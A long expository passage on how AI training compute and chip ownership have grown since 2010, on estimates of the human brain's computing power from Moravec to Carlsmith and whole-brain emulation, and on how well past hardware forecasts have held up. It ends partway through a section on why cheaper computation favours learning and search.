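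### Growth since 2010

In 2012 an image-recognition network called AlexNet beat older methods and drew many researchers to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Its makers trained it for five or six days on two consumer graphics chips. OpenAI estimates that the training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That much computation would cost about a dollar at the $2 an hour assumed earlier.

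From AlexNet in 2012 to the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI attributed some of this growth to better chips but most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most notable results used between one and eight chips. In the next two years, large projects used 10 to 100 chips, each about five times as fast.

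Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, pointed out that faster growth in computing power than people had realized could be bad news for AI, because each increase would have produced less progress than they thought and the growth would run into limits of cost sooner. He also returned to Hanson's question, noting that OpenAI's trend covered only the richest projects and would imply little about future progress if that progress depends on the computation available to a typical talented researcher.

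With a larger dataset of 123 systems, Sevilla and colleagues found slower growth than OpenAI had. They divided the history into three eras:

| Era | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Deep learning, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Large-scale models, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |

The large-scale era began with AlphaGo, when big companies started training models that used far more compute than others of their time. In this account, OpenAI measured such a steep rise because it fitted one trend to ordinary projects followed by these much larger ones. The division is partly a matter of judgment, since Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large models by intuition and then found a statistical rule to match. They also suspected that the slower growth among the large models was noise,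 and later data support this. Epoch AI finds fivefold yearly growth since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months.

In early 2022 the best-known estimate was still that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. In the CSET report *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated what continuing that trend would cost at the cloud prices of the time. The largest training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. If a dollar bought twice as much computation every two years, the run would still cost more than US GDP by May 2027, because compute was growing more than elevenfold a year and operations per dollar only 1.4-fold. They concluded that growth would slow within two or three years, if it had not already.

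The language model GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaFLOP/s-days of compute in 2020 (one is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), when the trend line was at 20,000. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By then the trend line would have been nearly a thousand times higher than Grok 4's total.

The fivefold yearly growth in compute continued, although Lohn and Musser had expected it to slow sharply as developers relied more on efficient algorithms and specialized applications. They had judged what people might pay by comparing AI with publicly funded science, but AI companies found paying customers. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Garfinkel's warning about cost has not come true so far either.

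### How much of the growth came from lower prices

Since compute equals spending times operations per dollar, dividing the growth in compute by the growth in operations per dollar gives the growth in spending. The two factors multiply, so logarithms are the natural way to share out the credit:

share due to price = log(growth in operations per dollar) / log(growth in compute).

Before 2010 the answer is roughly all of it. By Nordhaus's figures, operations per dollar grew about as fast as training compute until 1980 and faster after that. Spending on a typical notable training run must therefore have stayed flat or fallen. Since 2010 the shares have looked very different:

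| What grew | Compute, per year | Operations per dollar | Spending | Share due to price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI systems, 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 1.4× | 3.1× | 23% |
| Leading language models since 2020 | 5× | 1.5× | 3.4× | 25% |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 1.3× | 1.9× | 31% |
| All AI chips sold since 2024 | 2.5× | 1.5× | 1.7× | 43% |

The first two rows combine training compute with the price-performance figures from the previous section. For supercomputers, Epoch AI measured both compute and cost, and found that performance doubled every nine months and the purchase price every 13. Company accounts provide a check on the row for all chips. The biggest cloud companies' capital spending has been growing about 70 percent a year. Multiplying that growth (1.7) by the yearly growth in price-performance (1.49) gives about 2.5, which matches the growth Epoch AI finds in the computing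 power of chips sold.

Spending on the largest training runs may have grown somewhat more slowly than the table implies. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) priced the runs directly at cloud rental rates and found that their cost had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.1 to 3.1. Its period and models differ from the table's, and rental rates do not closely follow purchase prices. Even at 2.5-fold a year, higher spending would account for most of the growth in computing power.

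Developers have spent the extra money on more chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI attributes about 40 percent of the growth in training compute to the number of chips and about a third to training time, which has risen 1.4-fold a year for leading language models since 2020. Faster chips account for the remaining quarter or so.

Training time can't keep growing for long. If a run would take more than about nine months, a developer does better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that limit around 2027. After that, developers will have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

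The recent growth in training compute came mostly from higher spending. From 2010 to 2022, the amount of computation a dollar could buy grew 1.4-fold a year, or more than 50-fold in total, while the compute used to train notable systems grew by a factor of tens of millions. Without the fall in prices, each training run would have cost far more.

### Who has the computation now

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the world's AI chips totaled over 15 million H100-equivalents. A later estimate was that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running, because new chips take months to install. Both estimates convert chips to H100-equivalents by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers.

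According to Epoch AI, total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That rate includes a surge in 2023, when quarterly sales of computing power grew about sixfold. Sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and if that continues, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate.

Ownership of AI computing power is increasingly concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter, mostly in chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

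The companies that own the chips often rent them to others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, more than it had spent on all its computation the year before. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the largest developers were using in December 2025, whether they owned it or not:

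| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's total was about 17 times what it had been two years earlier. Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or between 38 and 51 percent of the chips running worldwide. The rest went to smaller AI companies, recommendation systems such as those that choose social media posts, and many other uses.

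Their spending has kept rising since. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic's spending, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, was growing even faster, about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) forecast that the big cloud companies' capital spending would approach $700 billion for the year, though some of that pays for power contracts, leases and upkeep.

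The leading laboratories can't outgrow the rest of the industry indefinitely. Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the world's AI computing power, and their share grew fourfold a year while the world's total grew threefold, they would be using about 80 percent of it within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips. To keep that supply growing fourfold a year, with chip performance per dollar improving 49 percent a year, the industry would have to multiply its spending by 2.7 every year, starting from perhaps a trillion dollars.

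Being compute-rich increasingly means having access to a very large data center as well as a large budget. The capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and had reached about 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2026. At 30 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, a data center of that size could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about two weeks. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest one, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. That is roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as the largest data center had in September 2024.

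Most universities are much further behind. A research group with eight H100s, again at 30 percent utilization, would need about 6,700 years to repeat the Grok 4 training run. It could repeat the transformer's original training run in about 50 minutes. OpenAI lists other influential results that took even less computing power, including Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a network's parameters. The group could rerun Adam's 2014 experiments in less than half a minute.

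These cheap breakthroughs are evidence that a researcher doesn't need a huge budget to invent an important method, but a small budget makes it hard to recognize that the method is important. Many of the gains measured in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* appear mainly on large training runs, so a university group may test a good idea and see little benefit.

OpenAI suggested in 2019 that governments consider more funding for academic AI research because experiments were becoming so expensive. Lohn and Musser doubted that a public computing program could match the largest research centers. That is even less likely now that single companies spend tens of billions of dollars each year. They recommended also training researchers to use computation efficiently and giving them access to large models they could not afford to train. They warned that otherwise a few rich laboratories would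 dominate the field and fewer people would learn to do the research.

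## How AI's computing power compares with the brain's

Moravec's statement that AI programs ran on less computing power than an insect has until 1990 depends on a conversion rate between nerve tissue and computer instructions. He based the rate on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs already did some of the same work.

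### The retina estimate

The human retina contains about 100 million neurons, the cells that process signals in a nervous system. It sends its results to the brain through the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibers. Moravec assumed that each fiber reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and that the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in comparable video. Matching the retina would therefore take

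1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimeters, which Moravec put at 100,000 times the retina's. If the rest of the brain computes as much per cubic centimeter as the retina does, matching all of it takes

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 10⁸ MIPS,

or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Divided among the brain's 100 billion neurons, this comes to 1,000 instructions per second each. At that rate, a housefly's 100,000 neurons are equivalent to 100 MIPS, and a 1-MIPS computer is equivalent to about 1,000 neurons. Moravec accepted that 1,000 instructions per second is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. His figure is for efficient programs that do the work of about a thousand neurons at a time without simulating each one.

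Moravec thought the brain's memory supported his estimate of 100 million MIPS. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS. Computers had stayed close to that ratio for decades. This support is weak because one byte per synapse was a round guess and the ratio in computers depends on what buyers want. Moravec also pointed to Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion with about a thirtieth of the computing power he estimated for the brain.

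### Volume or neuron count

The step from the retina to the whole brain is the most doubtful. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec called it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". In a comment on the 1998 paper, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a highly optimized and very regular structure. It also has to be flat, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more in the same space.

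Sandberg preferred to compare the number of neurons. By his count, the brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹², which is 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his ratio implies a smaller figure, not a larger one. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 10⁶ to 10⁷ MIPS, which is a hundredth to a tenth of Moravec's estimate.

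A separate calculation supports Sandberg's conclusion. He divided the cortex's 30 billion neurons into columns of about 100, each representing one unit of thought, and rounded the result to 10⁸ columns. If each column connects to 1 percent of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links. At 100 spikes (electrical pulses) a second, the links carry 10¹⁶ spikes a second. At one instruction per spike, that is 10¹⁶ instructions per second, or 10¹⁰ MIPS. Without the rounding, there would be 3 × 10⁸ columns, and the answer would be nine times larger because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns.

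Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than neuron count because evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same materials and energy. Evolution should therefore maximize the computation in each unit of volume, however many cells that takes. He also rejected counting spikes, since two structures can switch equally often but do very different amounts of useful work. His argument explains why neuron counts can mislead, but it doesn't establish that tissues with different functions do the same amount of computation per unit of volume. Moravec admitted that the error could go either way, because the retina may be unusually efficient, given how important vision is, or unusually inefficient, since it has to be thin enough to be transparent.

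In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s he estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹² operations per second by comparing switching in brains and circuits. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by neuron count and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the estimate to 10¹⁴.

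### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, examined four kinds of estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. A philosopher by training, he wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts. He thought it was unclear what it would mean for a number of FLOP/s to be "equivalent" to a brain, so he asked how many would be enough to perform every mental task a brain can, given the right software. He compared this to studying a steel bridge to work out how many bricks would be enough to do the same job, though a better design might need far fewer.

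| Method | What the estimate starts from | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Moravec's figure for the retina | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Functional | Neural networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Functional | Neural networks that classify images | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | Energy needed to erase information | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
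| Communication | Comparison with an Nvidia V100 chip | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication | Comparison with supercomputer networks | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the signals that cells send each other. He assumes that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and that the average neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times a second. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second. A simple model needs about 1 FLOP to calculate how each arriving spike affects the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP in case the process is more complicated, which brings the top of the range to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

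The same range allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. The upper end would cover a more detailed model than he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider necessary. He thinks learning probably fits within the range too, partly because many of the changes are slow. Other kinds of signaling probably add little, since they tend to be slower, less precisely targeted or rarer than spikes.

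The true requirement could still lie outside the range. One very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron would imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. But neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so modeling every one may be unnecessary. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower number more convincing.

The functional method estimates the computing power needed to do the job of one part of the brain, choosing a job computers can already do, and scales that up to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina. Carlsmith objects that the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It also anticipates motion, adapts to different lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks trained to predict the retina's output need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, though they may use far more computation than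 necessary. Scaling up to the brain adds more uncertainty, because the ratio of brain to retina ranges from 1,000 to 1,000,000 depending on whether the comparison uses mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

Carlsmith's estimate based on the visual cortex starts with EfficientNet-B2, a network that uses about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture. At ten pictures a second, roughly the human rate, it needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, a network as good as a person would need 100 times more, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and the task uses 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain. Dividing 10¹² by those fractions gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith calls his assumptions about the 100-fold increase and the share of the brain "very made-up". AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes a more confident conclusion from similar comparisons, that machines with around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceed the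 brain's basic functional capacity.

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a physical minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every FLOP erased one bit, that would be the most FLOP/s an ideal computer could perform on the same power. An ideal computer that multiplied numbers the way current chips do would erase more bits per FLOP, which lowers the cap to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The cap is not a strict limit on the computing power needed to replace the brain, because the brain may not perform anything like a FLOP, and a computer can in theory avoid nearly all erasures.

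The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information around, assuming that a well-designed system has computing power to match. Its two example estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. One compares communication within the brain to communication within a V100 GPU and finds that the brain's is no greater. The other, by AI Impacts, treats the brain as a network and applies the ratio of computing to communication found in eight supercomputers. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

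He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for the task, with less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are his personal judgments, and the science is unsettled. In the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, he adds that the experts he reached may have been unusually inclined to favor low figures.

### Copying the brain in detail

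A program that copies the brain's internal workings, and not just its abilities, may need far more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated the requirements at different levels of detail:

| What the program models | FLOP/s | Memory, in terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons and their connections | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Every neuron and its spikes | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
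| Electrical activity in separate parts of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| The same, with about 100 chemicals in each part | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| The same, with about 1,000 proteins and other chemicals | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

(The inputs listed for the second row are 10¹⁵ connections, 10 FLOP for each and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸.)

According to Grace (2015), participants in the workshop behind the roadmap thought the most plausible emulation levels were those requiring 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The lowest of these is a thousand times Carlsmith's preferred figure. The estimates are compatible because an emulation has to reproduce how a particular brain works, whereas Carlsmith's machine can use any method that gets the same results.

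Research since then has done little to narrow the range. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues still describe the hardware requirements as radically uncertain because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. They calculated the computing requirements of two simplified models, neither of which could form new long-term memories. Simulating a human brain with either model would take a large cluster, but no larger than xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 H100s have a combined peak of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, rather than at every time step, could cut the computation by a few orders of magnitude.

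Most other recent papers choose a figure from the older range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, give or take a factor of ten, as a convenient unit. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. The economic model *GATE* raises Carlsmith's number to about 3 × 10¹⁶ on the grounds that the brain is very efficient. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence for that range.

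*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher range, 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This range is based on 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per neuron per second, the fastest a neuron could fire. At one spike per second, the highest firing rate in Carlsmith's range, the same calculation gives 8.6 × 10¹³ to 8.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Much of the apparent disagreement about the brain's computing power therefore comes from different assumptions about how often neurons fire, or from whether estimates count the brain's peak or ordinary activity.

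### From a millionfold gap to parity

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, was already arguing that AI's computers were about a million times too slow. He reached that figure in two ways. In the first, he supposed that human vision applies about 1,000 successive operations, such as edge detection, to a million-point image ten times a second, which makes 10,000 operations on whole images every second. A PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories, needed about 160 seconds for one of them. The gap was

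10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million.

He then cut his estimate by a factor of about ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture. By this estimate, vision alone would take the computing power of about 100,000 PDP-10s.

In the second calculation, he compared how much new information each system could generate. He assumed 40 billion neurons that can each switch on or off every thousandth of a second, which gives 4 × 10¹³ bits per second. A PDP-10 could generate at most about 10⁷ bits per second, so the brain's rate was four million times higher. Both calculations are crude. The second assumes that every neuron makes a useful, unpredictable change a thousand times a second, at least a thousand times the spiking rate Carlsmith considers likely.

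Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10¹⁴ operations per second, which widened the gap with a 1-MIPS computer to a factor of a hundred million. The table shows how that gap closed, with one instruction counted as roughly one FLOP.

| Year | Hardware | Operations per second | Distance from 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1990 | Typical AI computer | 10⁶ | 100 million times too slow |
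| 1994 | Typical AI computer | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 million times too slow |
| 1998 | Typical AI computer | 5 × 10⁸ | 200,000 times too slow |
| 2012 | The two chips that trained AlexNet | About 10¹² | 100 times too slow |
| 2020 | One V100 | About 10¹⁴ | Equal |
| 2022 | One H100 | About 10¹⁵ | 10 times faster |

The AlexNet row gives the speed its makers achieved, and the last two rows give peak speeds. With Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, each machine's speed relative to the brain is ten times lower, so the H100 only just matches the brain. The largest data center of late 2026, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, has a peak of roughly 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, slightly above the level Carlsmith thought would very probably be enough.

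### How Moravec's forecasts have fared

In 1976 Moravec expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, so that $1 million would buy the equivalent of a million PDP-10s by 1986. But at the mid-1980s price of about $10,000 per MIPS, $1 million bought around 100 MIPS, about 10,000 times less than he had predicted.

His later forecasts were much more accurate. In the 1988 book he predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. By 2020 a V100 GPU cost about $10,000 and had a peak speed ten times higher, though that price didn't include the rest of the computer. In 1998 he predicted that within a decade the largest supercomputers would be more than powerful enough to match a brain. Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that cost about $100 million, passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008. At the rate supercomputers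 were then improving, the fastest would have passed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s around the end of 2004.

Moravec's best-known forecast was that a $1,000 machine would match the brain in the 2020s. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. At its peak 16-bit speed, a $1,000 share of one would provide

9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 1,000 / 26,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

Whether $1,000 of hardware matches Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power depends on how MIPS are converted to FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom found that across many computers, speed in millions of FLOP/s was about 2.3 × MIPS^0.89. Grace used their formula to convert Moravec's 10⁸ MIPS to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which $1,000 already bought in 2025. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, Moravec's estimate becomes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and $1,000 bought a little over a third of that. At Epoch AI's rate of improvement of 49 percent a year, $1,000 would buy the full amount about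 two and a half years later, still in the 2020s. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is 26 times what $1,000 bought in 2025, and at the same rate $1,000 would buy that much in about 2033.

| Brain estimate | Largest machine | One chip | $1,000 of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | About 2004 | By 2020 | 2025 to 2028 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith) | 2008 | 2022 | About 2033 |
| 10¹⁸ (every neuron and its spikes) | Early 2020s | Not yet | About 2050 |

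The later dates in the last column assume that the trend continues. The dates also rely on different number formats, since supercomputer rankings use more precise arithmetic than the 16-bit figures for AI chips. In addition, a buyer can't purchase a twenty-sixth of an H100, and the chip needs a server to run. Even so, a 1998 forecast of prices nearly three decades later was within a small factor of the actual prices.

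Moravec had grown less optimistic by then. In 2004 he expected the $1,000 machine by about 2030. In 2009, according to Grace, he wrote that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years because costs were falling more slowly. Grace saw no sign of a slowdown and thought 2015 prices were in line with Moravec's original chart. His original forecast now looks better than the 2009 revision, at least if his estimate of the brain's computing power is right.

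Sandberg and Bostrom's dates have proved less accurate. They expected $1 million to buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, or by 2042 if prices followed the trend for ordinary computers. In 2025, $1 million bought H100s with a combined peak of 3.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so the earlier date was much too optimistic. Grace expected renting 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to cost about $100 an hour by 2027. In October 2026, when an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour, it cost nearly $2,800 an hour.

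Moravec's biggest mistake was assuming that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less. He concluded that AI would have to wait for cheap hardware. Grace objected that even a $1 million machine would pay for itself if it replaced a worker earning $50 an hour and ran day and night for three years. A stronger objection comes from Moravec's own paper, which pointed out that a factory could train a program once on a very large computer and then copy it into any number of robots. Copying makes it worth spending far more on training than any single copy could earn, and AI companies did so long before a $1,000 machine came close to matching the brain.

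### Why equal speed is not equal ability

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, doubted from the start that speed was the main obstacle. In *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence"* (McCarthy, 1976), he wrote that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster, though he allowed that the shortest route might include Moravec's millionfold increase. He proposed testing this by letting a slow computer run for longer. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 should need 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, to process one large image as fully as a person does. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew how to solve vision by brute force, he should have been able to demonstrate it.

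Carlsmith notes that ResNet-152, a later image-recognition network, takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify an image but took about 10¹⁹ to train. A computer performing a million operations a second, with enough memory, could classify an image in under three hours but would need more than 300,000 years to train the network. McCarthy was right that the machines of 1976 could have run much better programs than anyone had written for them, but they were far too slow for the training that produced this one.

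Sandberg and Bostrom judged in 2008 that computers were already fast enough to simulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies in considerable detail. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues calculated that a single modern GPU could run their simplified models of a fly's brain. Yet *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says that emulations of such small brains are still some years away, mainly because of a lack of experimental data. Researchers have mapped all the connections in a fly's brain, but the map alone doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, and nobody has recorded the activity of every cell in any animal's brain.

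A simulation can have as many neurons as a human brain and still lack a person's abilities. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a network of 86 billion simulated neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, running on about 14,000 GPUs with a combined peak of 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, over a hundred times Carlsmith's figure. The simulation reproduces the brain's size and some of its large-scale organization, but not what a particular brain has learned.

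Conversely, a program can do some human tasks well with far less computing power than a brain. Reflection AI's language model Beam uses about 4.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. Producing 100 tokens a second, much faster than anyone can write, takes 4.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than 0.5% of Carlsmith's estimate. That estimate covers everything a brain can do, including seeing, moving and learning from experience, so Beam's performance doesn't refute it. But the date at which hardware matches the brain is a poor guide to when a machine will be able to do any particular job.

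Grace argued in 2015 that if Moravec's estimate was right, renting a brain's worth of computation already cost about $3 an hour. If hardware were nearly all that mattered, machines would already have been replacing people on a large scale. They were not, so either the brain needs more computation than Moravec thought or software was also a serious obstacle. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025), a researcher who evaluates AI systems, nevertheless considers Moravec largely vindicated. He is impressed by the claim that AI improves as researchers get faster hardware, which could hold even if nothing special happens when a machine reaches the brain's speed.

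### Memory, data movement and energy

A computer also needs memory. At one byte per synapse, Moravec's estimate for the brain is 100 terabytes. An H100, which matches Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed, has 80 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of that. Holding 100 terabytes in fast memory takes 1,250 H100s, which cost over $30 million in 2025. Moravec expected computers to keep about a megabyte of memory for every MIPS of speed, but AI chips have far less. Zanichelli and colleagues found that between the Japanese Earth Simulator of 2004 and the American supercomputer El Capitan twenty years later, speed increased 42,400-fold and memory only 540-fold.

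A shortage of memory has affected real brain simulations. Carlsmith describes how the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the connections in a brain model, so he had his program regenerate them at every step.

Moving data is often a tighter limit than storing it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that over the past few decades, peak computing speed has tripled every two years, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of exchanging data between chips 1.4-fold in the same interval. Over twenty years, these rates multiply computing speed by about 59,000, memory speed by 110 and communication speed by 29. Each GPU in the *Digital Twin Brain* cluster had 16 gigabytes of memory and could read a terabyte a second, so reading all of its memory once took 16 milliseconds. The model advanced in one-millisecond steps, so it could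 not run in real time if it had to read all of its memory at every step, however fast its arithmetic was.

The brain uses so little energy partly because its synapses both store and process information, so much less data has to travel than in a computer. In 1976 Moravec calculated that the brain came about ten billion times closer than a PDP-10 to the physical limit on energy efficiency. The PDP-10 drew 10 kilowatts to perform about a million operations a second. An H100 draws up to 700 watts to perform nearly 10¹⁵, or about ten billion times as many operations per joule. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it is still about 35 times as efficient as the H100.

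A data center can afford that difference in power use. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run an H100 for an hour costs about 7 cents, compared with $2.74 in rent. The difference matters more for a robot that has to carry its own battery. It matters much more when memory is included, because the 1,250 H100s needed to hold one byte per synapse would draw up to 875 kilowatts, as much as about 44,000 brains.

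## Why cheaper computation favours search and learning

Whether general methods overtake hand-built programs as computation gets cheaper depends on what each kind of program can do with extra operations.

### Two curves that cross

Some programs read printed letters by checking for features their programmers chose, such as a closed loop or a vertical stroke. A faster computer lets such a program finish sooner, but its answers stay the same, and someone has to write better rules to make it more accurate. A learning program can use the faster computer to adjust more parameters on more examples, and a search program can use it to examine more possible solutions, so both can improve without anyone learning more about letters.

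An invented example shows what follows. Let C be the computation a project can afford, with today's amount as 1, and suppose that two programs get these scores on some test:

hand-built program: 50 + 2 log₁₀(C)

general method: 20 + 8 log₁₀(C)

Each tenfold increase in computation adds 2 points to the first score and 8 to the second. The scores are equal when 6 log₁₀(C) = 30, which gives C = 10⁵.

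| Computation (C) | Hand-built program | General method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 |
| 10³ | 56 | 44 |
| 10⁵ | 60 | 60 |
| 10⁷ | 64 | 76 |

How long the general method takes to catch up depends on how fast C grows. At 49 percent a year, Epoch AI's figure for the improvement in AI chips per dollar, the wait is

log(10⁵) / log(1.49) ≈ 29 years.

A project would reach the crossover in about 10 years if its funding rose fast enough for its computing power to grow 3.3-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the world's total AI computing capacity. On a fixed budget, the wait would be most of a career.

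The example also shows why a sensible researcher might choose the hand-built program. Over a three-year project on a fixed budget, C grows about 3.3-fold, which adds 4 points to the general method but still leaves it far behind. A researcher who instead adds rules worth 6 points to the hand-built program has a clear success to publish. But those 6 points only move the crossover from 10⁵ to 10⁶, a delay of less than six years at the slower growth rate and two years at the faster one.

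### Reading letters and recognizing speech

Moravec described such a change in his 1998 paper. At 1 MIPS, he wrote, the best results came from hand-crafted programs that got the most out of every instruction. At 100 MIPS, programs could compare their input with a wide range of hypotheses. These programs had so many parameters that learning programs set them better than overworked programmers could.

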